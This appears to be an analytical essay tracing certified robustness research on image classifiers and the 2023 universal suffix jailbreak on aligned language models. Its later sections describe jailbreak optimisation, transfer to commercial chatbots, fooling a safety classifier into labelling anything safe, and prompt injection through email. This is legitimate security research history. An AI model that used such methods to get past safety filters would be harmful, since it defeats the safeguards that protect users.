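*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 36/255 to 38.3%, with a clean accuracy of 49.0%. On CIFAR-10 at the same radius, certified accuracy rose from 70.0% (clean 82.1%) to 78.1% (clean 87.0%). Extra layers near the end of the network added 3.4 points, two changes that kept those layers from stretching their inputs added 2.2, and better use of artificially generated training pictures added 2.5. The starting network had already used some generated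 pictures, so the last figure understates their effect. When the final network was trained on real pictures alone, its certified accuracy was only 69.2%. The researchers think generated pictures help because they are easier on average, which lets a tightly constrained network use less of its capacity on odd cases.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) then scaled the approach up to between one and two billion parameters. Its network relies on orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length and so never stretch a change. Earlier methods trained unrestricted numbers and converted them into orthogonal matrices at every step, which took a lot of computation. *LipNeXt* updates the matrices along a path that keeps them orthogonal, using an approximation that takes little computation and correcting it regularly. To combine information from neighbouring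 parts of a picture, it shifts some of the numbers sideways or up and down, which doesn't stretch a change either. The largest version certified 41.2% of ImageNet at 36/255, with a clean accuracy of 57.0%.

The table collects the main ImageNet results, all for the ℓ2 norm.

| Radius | Work | Year | Method | Certified | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* | 2023 | Lipschitz | 35.0% | 45.6% |
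| 36/255 | *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* | 2023 | Lipschitz | 38.3% | 49.0% |
| 36/255 | *LipNeXt* | 2026 | Lipschitz | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| 0.5 | Cohen and colleagues | 2019 | Smoothing | 49% | 67% |
| 0.5 | Carlini and colleagues | 2022 | Smoothing | 71.1% | 82.8% |
| 1.0 | Cohen and colleagues | 2019 | Smoothing | 37% | 57% |
| 1.0 | Carlini and colleagues | 2022 | Smoothing | 54.3% | 77.1% |
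| 1.0 | *LipNeXt* | 2026 | Lipschitz | 22.4% | 41.0% |

At radius 1.0, the best Lipschitz network of 2026 is still well behind where smoothing was in 2019. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Lipschitz network's certificates have no built-in chance of error and need only one run of the network. The two approaches are closer on CIFAR-10, where the 2023 Lipschitz network reached 35.1% certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 1.0 and the 2022 diffusion method reached 35.5%. Their clean accuracies were 68.1% and 81.5% respectively.

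It is unclear whether size alone will close the gap on ImageNet. On a 400-class subset at radius 1.0, making the *LipNeXt* network four times wider raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0% and clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%, with no sign of levelling off. Adding layers stopped helping somewhere between 32 and 128. On the full dataset at 36/255, a rival network with only 86 million parameters had already reached 40.7% certified accuracy and 52.3% clean accuracy using generated images. *LipNeXt*, with two billion parameters and no generated images, scored half a point higher on certified accuracy and nearly five points higher on clean accuracy.

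### Eight brightness levels on CIFAR-10

Wong and Kolter's convex relaxation dealt mainly with ℓ∞ balls. The usual hard test is CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, where each colour value can change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The best network in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) classified about 29% of unaltered test pictures correctly, and about 22% of test pictures were certified at this radius.

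By 2022, SortNet, a network designed to limit its sensitivity to ℓ∞ changes, had reached a certified score of 40.4%, with a clean accuracy of about 55%. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) added generated images to the training data and reached 41.78%. The certified score had roughly doubled in the four years to 2022, then rose by little more than a point in the next year. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) was still comparing well-known training methods on the same dataset at the same radius.

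For comparison, *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on Lipschitz networks, puts the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier at 74% accuracy under attack at the same radius. That score is empirical, so a future attack could lower it. But loose proofs do not explain most of the difference. *CTBENCH* (2024) retrained and tested networks using several methods that compute upper and lower bounds layer by layer. One network had a clean accuracy of 49.96%, a certified accuracy of 35.25% and an accuracy of 35.69% under actual attacks. Even a perfect proof after training could have added less than half a percentage point to its certified accuracy. Training the network to make its robustness easy to prove had made it a poor classifier.

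### A third of a brightness level

The ℓ2 radii in the ImageNet results are very small. A standard ImageNet classifier takes a picture of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, 150,528 numbers in all. If an attacker spreads an ℓ2 change of 0.5 evenly over them, each number moves by

0.5 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0013

on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about a third of one brightness level in 255. An ordinary image file, which stores whole levels, could not even record it. At the radius of 36/255 that the Lipschitz papers use, the even change is less than a tenth of a level.

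A real attacker would concentrate the change on fewer values. With the same budget of 0.5, they could move about 16,000 values by one level each, a hundred by nearly 13 levels, or a single one by half the scale. The ℓ∞ test is still far more demanding, because moving every value of an ImageNet picture by 8 levels is an ℓ2 change of about 12, roughly 24 times the radius at which Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1%.

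These certificates still rule out real attacks, because ordinary classifiers often fall to almost zero accuracy against ℓ2 changes of 0.5. But a higher score at a fixed radius does not protect against rotations and other attacks outside the norm ball. The rise from 49% to 71% means that more pictures carry the guarantee, but the guarantee on each one is no wider than in 2019. Scores at larger radii are a better measure of how far the protection extends, and they have risen too. At radius 2.0, they went from 19% (with 57% clean accuracy) in 2019 to 39.4% in 2024. A change of size 2.0, spread evenly over a picture, shifts each pixel value by about one and a third levels.

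### Did the numbers stall?

Certification scores for ℓ2 changes on ImageNet almost stopped improving between late 2019 and early 2022, then jumped. Kolter helped produce the jump in June 2022, and the steady run of certification preprints under his name ended four months later, so flat scores don't easily explain why he moved away from the field. Fredrikson's scores were rising before, during and after his work on the suffix attack. Scores on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 came closer to stagnating, but only from around 2022, and this was never the main test for Fredrikson's Lipschitz networks.

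Progress has become harder. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy. At that rate, further gains would soon require more images than anyone has. They also point out that the scores themselves can be wrong. Researchers who checked the original code for the 2021 Lipschitz certificates built a model that the code certified on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at radius 1.58, even though attacks succeeded within that distance. They built the model to expose the flaw, so its score can't be used to estimate how far off published scores might be. Brau and colleagues add that *LipNeXt* trains with low-precision arithmetic, so whether its bound is valid depends on rounding throughout the process. These problems seem unlikely to account for the whole rise from 35% to 41%, but differences of half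 a point deserve little weight.

### Did the proofs stall?

The case for stagnation is stronger here. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues used the 2019 smoothing formula unchanged, since it was already the best possible using votes alone. The later Lipschitz papers kept essentially the 2021 check. The two methods are also more similar than they look. Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing followed by Φ⁻¹ gives each label a score with a Lipschitz bound of 1/σ for any base classifier, and that the 2019 radius follows from this.

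Researchers had also found limits to both of Kolter's early methods, randomized smoothing and convex relaxation, by 2020. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved for a broad class of noise that the largest ℓ∞ radius smoothing can certify shrinks with the square root of the number of pixel values. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, showed that keeping the ℓ∞ radius fixed as pictures grow requires so much noise that it eventually overwhelms the picture. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) extended the ℓ∞ limit to every smoothing method that uses only the probability of a correct vote, and found that the ℓ2 radius such methods can certify does not grow with the size of the picture. For convex relaxation,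 Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, used more than 22 years of processor time to find the best bounds that a large family of methods could give. Those bounds did little to close the gap between what attacks could break and what the methods could certify. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) got past this barrier with a tighter shape around each unit of the network.

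As that last result suggests, a barrier for one family of proofs gives researchers a reason to look outside it, and some did. Kolter's own group kept publishing faster and tighter verification methods until 2022. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) certifies a denoiser that works in many steps, using tools from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a program's output can reveal about its input. It uses the same diffusion model and classifier as the 2022 paper.

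Still, most of the gains after 2019 came from better networks, better training and more data, while the proofs changed little. The largest improvement in years, in 2022, came from using two networks that other people had built. For smoothing, this pattern is partly a sign of success, since there was little left to prove about the basic method. It may also have made the subject less attractive to researchers who had come to it from mathematical optimisation. That is plausible, but none of them has said so.

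### Did practical use stall?

Practical use of certified classifiers had hardly begun, as even Mangal and colleagues conceded, and lost accuracy and added computation explain much of the reason. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used in 2022 scores 88.6% on ordinary ImageNet pictures. In their certified system it scores 82.8%, and each certificate takes 10,000 passes through two large networks. A Lipschitz network needs only one pass, but the best of them gets 57.0% of ordinary pictures right. A company that used it would give up about thirty points of accuracy for protection against changes that average a tenth of a brightness level.

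Researchers have demonstrated certified robustness on practical tasks. *Denoised Smoothing* reported in 2020 that it could provably defend online image-recognition services, and Brau and colleagues mention recent research on certified networks that outline structures in medical scans. But *Position* (2025), a paper on whether certified robustness amounts to security, warned that today's guarantees may offer "more security theater than actual security" to users who don't follow the technical details. Such users may well not ask which norm and radius a "certified robust" model's guarantee covers.

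The 14-point jump to 71% on ImageNet was a year old when the attack paper noted, in July 2023, that defences were going unused. If that gain had not brought in users, Kolter and Fredrikson had little reason to expect that a few more points would.

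## What did chatbots offer that image classifiers did not?

Even a certificate that required no extra computation and did not reduce accuracy would have had limited use, because few real attackers would stay inside a norm ball. People were already attacking chatbots, and researchers could state the problem without a norm ball. Critics reply that the new problem is much harder to define than the old one, and that another decade of work on it may achieve little.

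### The complaint about norm balls

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued against norm balls in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, five years before the suffix attack. One of the colleagues was Ian Goodfellow, whose 2014 paper had introduced the fast gradient attack. The group counted well over fifty papers on defences that assumed the attacker receives a picture drawn at random from the data and may change it by at most ε in some norm. They then looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need their changes to be undetectable, and could not find a compelling example.

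Papers often justified the rules with the example of a stop sign altered so subtly that only a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that a vandal could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the designers of self-driving cars have to cope with missing ones anyway. The other common examples had similar problems. Malware writers can use any code that does the job, so they have no reason to limit themselves to slight changes to a random existing program. Someone trying to get past a face-recognition checkpoint with a guard on duty needs a disguise that fools the guard too.

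Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most pictures it is a large change by any of the usual norms.

Gilmer and colleagues suggested classifying attackers by what they are free to submit. Someone who streams a pirated boxing match can crop or reframe the video as long as viewers can still enjoy it. A spammer can write anything that delivers the advertisement. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything up to its camera. Most people who try to jailbreak a chatbot are like the thief, because they can type whatever they like and don't need to hide it from anyone.

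Kolter knew these objections and partly shared them. In the slides for a 2018 tutorial, Mądry and Kolter, in *Adversarial Robustness*, listed rotations and other alternatives to norm balls and called the choice "an important question (that we put aside)". They added that researchers still had to confront small changes within a norm ball. (Aleksander Mądry had helped develop the best-known form of adversarial training.)

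Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, came back to the question. They wrote that real attacks can be "virtually impossible to write down as a formal set of equations", so they had a network learn the set of allowed changes from examples. They used pairs of pictures, such as the same scene under two kinds of lighting, to train a generator g. It takes a picture x and a list of numbers z and returns an altered picture. The allowed set is then

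S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}

The norm ball now limits the numbers that control the lighting instead of the pixels, so existing defences, including randomized smoothing, can work with the learned set. However, a guarantee covers only what the generator can produce, and Wong and Kolter acknowledged that such a set lacks the mathematical rigour of earlier ones. Someone also has to collect suitable pairs for each new kind of change.

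### The two threat models

An attack on an image classifier needs a limit because the right answer depends on the picture. Let h be the classifier and y(x) the correct label for a picture x. The attacker is looking for a picture x′ that the classifier gets wrong:

h(x′) ≠ y(x′)

Nobody has a formula for y, which is why people train classifiers in the first place. Researchers therefore start from a picture x whose label they know and assume that the correct label stays the same throughout some set S(x) around it. The attacker's task becomes

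find x′ in S(x) such that h(x′) ≠ y(x)

S(x) is usually a norm ball. Without a set like this, the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the classifier would be right to change its answer.

A month before the suffix attack, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, wrote down the corresponding task for an aligned language model:

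find X such that isToxic(Gen(X)) is true

X is the attacker's text, Gen(X) is the model's reply and isToxic is a test for forbidden content. If the model's output is partly random, the attacker needs the test to be true with more than some small probability. The formula contains no original input and no distance from one. Developers want the model never to produce forbidden content, whatever anyone types, so the attacker cannot cheat by writing text that changes the right answer.

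Removing the limit does not make the attacker's task trivial, either. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* describes how researchers used unlimited attacks to check their tests of image defences. Such an attack ought to succeed every time, so if a defence survived one, something was wrong with the test. This check does not work for chatbots, because in early 2025 even unlimited attacks failed against some models unless people did a lot of manual work. Gilmer and colleagues had asked for threat models in which neither side wins automatically, and unlimited attacks on chatbots meet that condition.

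Attackers still do not control the model's entire input. A chatbot program places the user's message between earlier messages and markers that the user cannot edit, and Carlini, Nasr and colleagues let their attacker write only the user's part. They also noted that a third-party attacker may face stricter limits. For example, a stranger who hides instructions in an email for someone's virtual assistant may need the email to look normal to its recipient.

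*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (July 2023) makes a similar comparison. Changing a word is almost always visible, so researchers who attacked text classifiers had to make sure their edits did not alter the correct answer, for instance by allowing only synonyms. In theory, no edit should make an aligned model produce harmful content, so Zou, Wang, Kolter and Fredrikson called this threat model "substantially more clear-cut than in other attacks". But they were mainly comparing it with attacks on text classifiers, in a review of related work, so the remark is weak evidence of why they moved on from images.

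Elsewhere in the paper, they asked why earlier attacks on language models had done so poorly, given that their own method made only small changes to existing ones. They suspected that researchers were still thinking in terms of text classifiers, where fooling the program with gibberish proves little. They added that extracting harmful content may have become a reasonable goal only once language models were powerful enough. This would explain why the attack came in 2023 rather than earlier, but not why anyone would stop working on certificates.

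### Real attackers

Chatbots had real attackers, whereas researchers had to imagine one for the stop sign. When the suffix attack appeared, ChatGPT had been public for about eight months and people were already jailbreaking it by hand. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues describe an early trick in which users claimed to be studying the harms of language models and asked ChatGPT for examples of what a model should not say.

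Developers were also building language models into other software. *Not what you've signed up for*, first posted in February 2023, describes attacks on these applications through the text they process. For example, an assistant that reads and writes someone's email might follow instructions in an attacker's message and send the attacker private emails.

According to the attack paper, publishing the method would do little direct harm for the time being, since handmade jailbreaks were already widespread, but the risks would grow as people gave language models the power to act on their own. Kolter raised the same concern in his December 2023 talk.

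Researchers who wanted to do useful security work had good reason to prefer chatbots, which had plenty of attackers and hardly any protection that had survived serious testing. Certificates for image classifiers offered strong protection, but against a kind of attacker that Gilmer and colleagues could not find.

### The case that the problem got worse

Nicholas Carlini, who worked with Kolter on the 2022 smoothing result, thinks the new problem is worse in most respects. He made this case with Javier Rando, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr in a paper first posted in February 2025 and now called *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. (ML is machine learning, and LLMs are large language models.) They accept that norm-ball robustness was a toy problem, but note that it had clear rules and was still largely unsolved after a decade of work. They argue that the problems researchers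 now study are harder to define, solve and evaluate, and warn that another decade may bring no meaningful progress.

Judging whether a chatbot's reply is harmful is partly a matter of opinion, unlike checking whether a classifier mislabelled a cat. Most people also could not tell whether a set of bomb-making instructions would work. In a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said he did not know how to write a mathematical function that equals 1 every time a model gives instructions for a bomb and 0 otherwise.

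The set of attacks is just as hard to define. People have used role play, gibberish, very long prompts and conversations spread over many messages. Some attackers who can download a model retrain it or remove parts of it. That would be pointless against an image classifier, since anyone can retrain one to give wrong answers, but a retrained chatbot may still hold dangerous information the attacker wants. It is also unclear which attacks should count. If a user pastes in a harmful passage and the model repeats it on request, the exchange meets the formal definition of a successful attack, but the user has gained nothing.

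Rando and colleagues say the problems are harder to solve partly because gradients are less useful for text, which can only change by a whole word or piece of a word at a time. The number of possible prompts is also practically endless. Automated attacks therefore aim for a substitute goal, such as making the reply begin with "Sure", and Rando and colleagues report that human experts still find stronger attacks. This also hurts defenders, who cannot automatically search for the worst attacks and train the model against them. Rando and colleagues also see little hope for principled defences, such as certificates, without a formal goal or a bounded set of attacks.

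A failed attack on a language model is poor evidence that the model is safe. In 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues constructed cases in which they knew a successful input existed, and the best text attacks of the time still failed to find it.

Evaluation is difficult even when an attack produces output. Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether the reply is harmful. According to Rando and colleagues, many such judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as harmful, and attackers can fool the judges as well. A defence that filters replies with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing everything the judge misses. A model that refuses every request also looks perfectly safe, so researchers have to measure how useful a defended model remains across an open-ended range of tasks. Companies also update their chatbots without announcing it, which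 often makes earlier tests impossible to repeat.

In the talk, Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a defence for image classifiers worked. He showed one from a leading security conference whose accuracy rose under its inventors' own attack. He changed one character of the code so that the attack followed the gradient in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. He did not think anyone could evaluate a defence for language models as reliably. He allowed that text might be easier to defend, because a prompt of a thousand words gives an attacker far fewer options than a picture with a million continuous values, but he worried that nobody would be able to tell whether a defence had succeeded.

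### Objections and later evidence

Rando and colleagues consider the objection that the problems look harder because the field has finally taken on real security. Researchers could have invented a norm ball for chatbots, such as by limiting jailbreaks to adding a prefix of fixed length, but most chose to study attackers without artificial limits. This is a fair point, and Rando and colleagues accept that research on real vulnerabilities is worthwhile. They ask researchers to be explicit about whether they are studying those vulnerabilities or trying to advance scientific understanding, which Rando and colleagues believe requires exactly defined problems.

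Rando and colleagues argue that it is hard to define what a chatbot must never say, let alone test it, because an attacker can break a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions and combine the answers. They are responding to another objection, the defender's version of the "clear-cut" argument, which holds that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than errors on images. On this view, a classifier has to answer "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat, while a chatbot only has to avoid giving out instructions for explosives, whatever the context.

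Some researchers think it may be enough to make failures rare by surrounding the model with filters and keeping the details secret. Rando and colleagues agree that this has protected users, but warn that it also prevents outsiders from testing these systems rigorously. Others point out that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues concede that this may be true in general, but they see much less improvement against the strongest attacks, and most models still produced harmful content under attack.

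Leo Schwinn and colleagues make a similar diagnosis in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, written at about the same time, but they are more hopeful. They call the move to language models a "fresh start" that lets researchers avoid their earlier mistakes. They also point out that jailbreak tests don't separate what a developer trained the model to refuse from how well those refusals hold up under attack. Some tests, for example, count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, even though some developers never trained their models to avoid it. They recommend testing one kind of harm at a time, on models that other researchers can download.

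Recent papers support the complaint about evaluation. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) found sources of bias and noise at several stages of the usual tests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concluded that language models acting as judges do not measure robustness reliably. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reported that jailbreaks still caused "especially egregious safety failures" in modern models, and that red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, often lacked consistent rigour.

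MLCommons, an industry group that publishes benchmarks, has tried to improve the measurements. The first version of its jailbreak benchmark compared each system's results with and without attacks. In principle this helps with the copyright problem, because a model that reproduces protected text on an ordinary request fails in both conditions, so the failure doesn't affect the difference between them. But *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) acknowledges that the choice of test method could still affect the results of earlier versions, which made it hard to tell whether a score reflected the system or the test.

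### One bad reply or every possible prompt

Both sides can be right, because attackers and defenders need different things from a definition of harm. Let H(r) mean that a reply r is harmful. An attacker who wants to show that a model is vulnerable has to establish that

there is an X for which H(Gen(X)) is true

One blatant case is enough. The attacker can choose a reply that nearly everyone would call harmful, and does not need to know exactly where harm begins or what other attacks exist. The defender has to establish that

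for every X, H(Gen(X)) is false

Defending a chatbot requires a decision on every borderline reply and every possible prompt, so a proof is especially hard to formulate. With image classifiers, the norm ball and the known label gave attackers and defenders the same precisely defined problem. The attacker's problem became more realistic with chatbots and stayed fairly clear, but the defender's became vague.

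Success was clear-cut in only one of the attack paper's two tests. In that test, the attack succeeded only if the model produced an exact harmful string, which a program can check. In the other, it succeeded if the model made a "reasonable attempt" at a harmful task, and the researchers conceded that deciding this may require human judgment. The attack undoubtedly made models do things their developers had trained them to refuse, but the success rates in the second test depend partly on what the researchers counted as an attempt.

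Kolter worried most about language models that read text from strangers and can act on it. What counts as a successful attack is often clearer for these systems. Rando and colleagues note that researchers can directly check whether an attacker got a model to send an unauthorised email. But the attacker's options remain unlimited, and a realistic test requires a working copy of the email system and any other tools the model can use.

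Rando and colleagues also defend the kind of work that Kolter and Fredrikson did in 2023. They write that showing people can manipulate language models into producing harmful content is valuable, even if nobody can measure harm precisely. But for researchers who want to advance the science, they recommend small, formally defined problems, with the norm ball as their example.

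## What did the 2023 attack take from research on images?

Most of the ideas behind the suffix attack came from work on image classifiers. Zou, Wang, Kolter and Fredrikson treated a jailbreak as an optimisation problem, looked for one piece of text that would work on many requests, and found that text built using one model also worked on others. Researchers had done all three with images by 2016. The search method was harder to copy because words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can.

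In July 2023, Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* linked the attack to a 2020 project in which Fredrikson and others fooled image classifiers with minor changes to the images, and called the methods "similar". The attack paper supports this. The borrowed ideas came from work on attacks rather than certificates. Kolter and Fredrikson could use what they knew about breaking classifiers almost at once, but their robustness proofs had no obvious use against an attacker who can type anything.

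### Ideas that carried over

Szegedy and colleagues had found their adversarial examples by numerical optimisation. A similar search could find prompts that make a chatbot more likely to start complying with a harmful request. It could replace the slow guesswork people had been using to write jailbreaks.

The early image attacks computed a separate change for every picture. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) found single faint patterns that made a classifier mislabel most of the pictures they were added to. According to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), these patterns fooled classifiers on up to 93% of pictures, and one computed for a single network fooled five others at least 56% of the time. The suffix attack likewise uses a fixed piece of text that a user can add to almost any request.

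Wallace, Feng and colleagues had already applied this idea to text in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019). They searched for short sequences of words that would have the same effect on any input. In one test, a program had to recognise when one sentence follows from another, and a trigger cut its accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. Another trigger made GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, produce racist text even when the surrounding text was not about race. The group needed full access to one model to find the triggers, but the triggers transferred to other models on every task.

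The Carnegie Mellon researchers also followed Carlini and colleagues' rule that a tester should assume the attacker knows how a defence works. Claude's chat interface seemed to be filtering some requests before they reached the model, but in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the researchers put little faith in the filter. Similar detectors for images had always failed because attackers could target the detector and the classifier together.

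Kolter gave a quicker demonstration in his December 2023 talk. Meta had just released Llama Guard, a language model that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. Later the same day, his group ran the attack directly on it and found text that made it label anything as safe. He acknowledged that Meta had not designed it to withstand such attacks.

### Words instead of pixels

An attacker who wants to fool an image classifier can brighten a pixel slightly, and the gradient shows whether that helps. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so an attacker can't change a token slightly and has to swap it for another. The gradient estimates the effect of a small change, but a swap is a large change, so the estimate is often wrong.

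A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and those numbers can vary smoothly. Attacking the embeddings directly is easy, but the result hardly ever corresponds to real text, and the public can only send a chatbot text. Kolter said the attack worked partly because the group avoided doing this. They kept to real tokens throughout and used gradients only as a rough guide.

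Some of the text the search found was also partly readable, whereas the patterns that fool image classifiers usually mean nothing to people. Kolter said the search even rediscovered a trick that people had found by hand. He took this as a hint that there may be fewer working attacks than the number of possible texts suggests, which would help defenders.

### February to June 2023

Three groups worked on parts of the problem in the months before the attack. The first paper, *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (Maus et al., 2023), came from Kolter's former student Eric Wong and his new colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania. It used an existing attack on image classifiers to search for prompts. The attack needs only the model's outputs, so it can work on systems whose parameters are secret. Because prompts are made of words rather than numbers, the researchers searched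 over embeddings and moved each candidate to the nearest real tokens.

Their attack could make an image generator draw dogs when the prompt asked for a mountain, or make a language model write incoherent or irrelevant text, but they were not trying to get past a model's refusals. They pointed out that earlier attacks on text started from a clean example and stayed close to it, while a prompt has no such starting point.

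*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, March 2023) presented the same kind of search as a tool for developers who want to find failures before release. The developer writes a score for the behaviour of interest, such as a harmless prompt about a celebrity followed by an insulting completion, and the program searches for the prompt and the completion together. It found hundreds of such cases in GPT-2, and the prompts often caused similar failures in the much larger GPT-3. One of the four researchers, Aditi Raghunathan, was at Carnegie Mellon. The two models they searched, GPT-2 and GPT-J, had not been through safety training.

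In June, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tried the existing methods on Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot made by training Meta's LLaMA further on ChatGPT's answers. Jones and colleagues' method made GPT-2 produce a chosen toxic phrase in 84% of cases and LLaMA in 61%, but Vicuna in only 8%.

The failed attack on Vicuna could mean that the model was robust or that the attack was weak. To find out, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues built test cases on GPT-2 that they had already solved by brute force, so a good attack should have solved them all. The method of Jones and colleagues solved 11%, and only 31% when it could change ten times as much text. A second method, GBDA, solved 3% and just under 10% under the same conditions. Failed attacks were therefore very weak evidence that Vicuna was safe. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had shown the same problem in image research in 2018.

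Carlini, Nasr and colleagues then attacked models that accept pictures as well as text. They used standard methods from image research to change the pixels instead of the words, and succeeded every time on all four systems they tried. The language model receives a picture as a set of embeddings, so the attacks showed that some embeddings could make it produce harmful text. The researchers conjectured that a better search would find ordinary text with the same effect.

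The suffix attack confirmed the conjecture about a month later. The project page for *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* lists Carlini and Nasr as co-authors, although the university's announcement names only the other four.

### The attack and its results

The researchers used a computer to search for text that made open-weight chatbots comply with many different harmful requests. They then tried the same text on commercial chatbots whose parameters they couldn't see. "We didn't set out to attack proprietary large language models," Fredrikson said. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the group had already broken Meta's chatbot and was discussing the result when Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT.

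On the test that required the model to produce an exact harmful string, the attack succeeded 88% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna. AutoPrompt, the best earlier method, from 2020, succeeded 25% of the time. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's safety-trained chatbot, the attack succeeded 57% of the time and AutoPrompt 3%.

The gap was much smaller on the test that counted any reasonable attempt. With either method, a single piece of text worked on 98% of new requests to Vicuna. The researchers had given AutoPrompt the same goal as their own method, to make the model begin a compliant answer, and that goal was enough to succeed on a weakly protected chatbot. The better search made a difference on Llama 2, where the new method reached 84% and AutoPrompt 35%.

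For the commercial models, they used 388 requests that had played no part in the search. The table shows how often each model complied.

| Model | Request alone | Best single attack text | Combined attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The combined figures count a request as a success if any one of several attack texts worked. That is reasonable for an attacker who can keep trying, but it makes each text look more reliable than it was. PaLM-2 also gave eight answers each time, and one harmful answer counted as a success. The paper reports its results slightly inconsistently, giving 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4 in the running text but "up to 84%" for the two in the introduction. None of this changes the overall picture,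 and all five models are no longer current.

People could still improve on the automated attack. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked. The attack also succeeded on Claude 2 in at least one case after some manual preparation, so the 2.1% success rate for that model applies only to the fully automatic version.

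The group shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, then released the method and code. They argued that the techniques were simple and had appeared before in similar forms, and that any determined team would find them. They expected the published examples to stop working but didn't know whether anyone could fix the underlying weakness. By December, Kolter thought most companies had done little more than block the exact text from a news article. Anthropic may have been an exception. Claude 1 had become much harder to attack, and he suspected that the company had given it whatever protected Claude 2.

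### Why had nobody done it sooner?

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* concedes that all the main elements of its attack had "existed in very similar forms" and attributes the attack's success to combining them carefully. Since the elements already existed, it is odd that nobody had combined them successfully earlier. The researchers blamed the weakness of earlier language models and habits left over from work on text classifiers.

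The first half of this answer is weak, because Wallace and colleagues had already used universal triggers in 2019 to make a language model write racist text, and Jones and colleagues were plainly not thinking about classifiers either. The second half is stronger, because with GPT-2 there were no refusals to overcome and little dangerous information to extract.

AutoPrompt's results on Vicuna support the same conclusion. The search method was three years old by 2023, but Vicuna came out only in March of that year, about four months before the suffix attack appeared. This suggests that the field was not especially slow, since it had the tools before it had a model worth using them on.

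### Why do the attacks transfer?

The researchers first suspected that Vicuna resembled GPT-3.5 because it had learned from ChatGPT's answers. In image research, attacks transfer especially well between a model and a copy trained on its outputs. This would explain why GPT-3.5 was the easiest commercial target. In the paper's partial test of this idea, attack text built on LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs did better than text built on other models. But the result is an average over several commercial models, so it doesn't show that training on Claude's outputs helps attacks on Claude in particular.

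Later work gives the idea some indirect support. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the attack on 13 open-weight models and found that transfer was inconsistent. Text built on Vicuna and similar models had, on average, no effect on three chatbots trained on human preferences, including Llama 2. The original result on GPT-3.5 held up, even though OpenAI had also trained that model on human preferences. GPT-3.5's link to Vicuna may be one reason for the exception. Meade and colleagues saw little transfer to GPT-4, but OpenAI could have patched that model by then.

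Kolter thought copying could not fully explain the results, since the attack also worked on models with no such link to Vicuna. He dismissed similar architecture as a cause and thought the training data was a more likely one. Companies train their models on much of the same internet text, and he suspected that strings which look random to people contain meaningful patterns that models learn from that text. He took the idea from research on images, where Mądry and others had argued that classifiers rely on "non-robust features", patterns that people can't interpret but that help predict the label. The same attacks will fool two classifiers that learn the same patterns. At the time, he called all of this a hypothesis.

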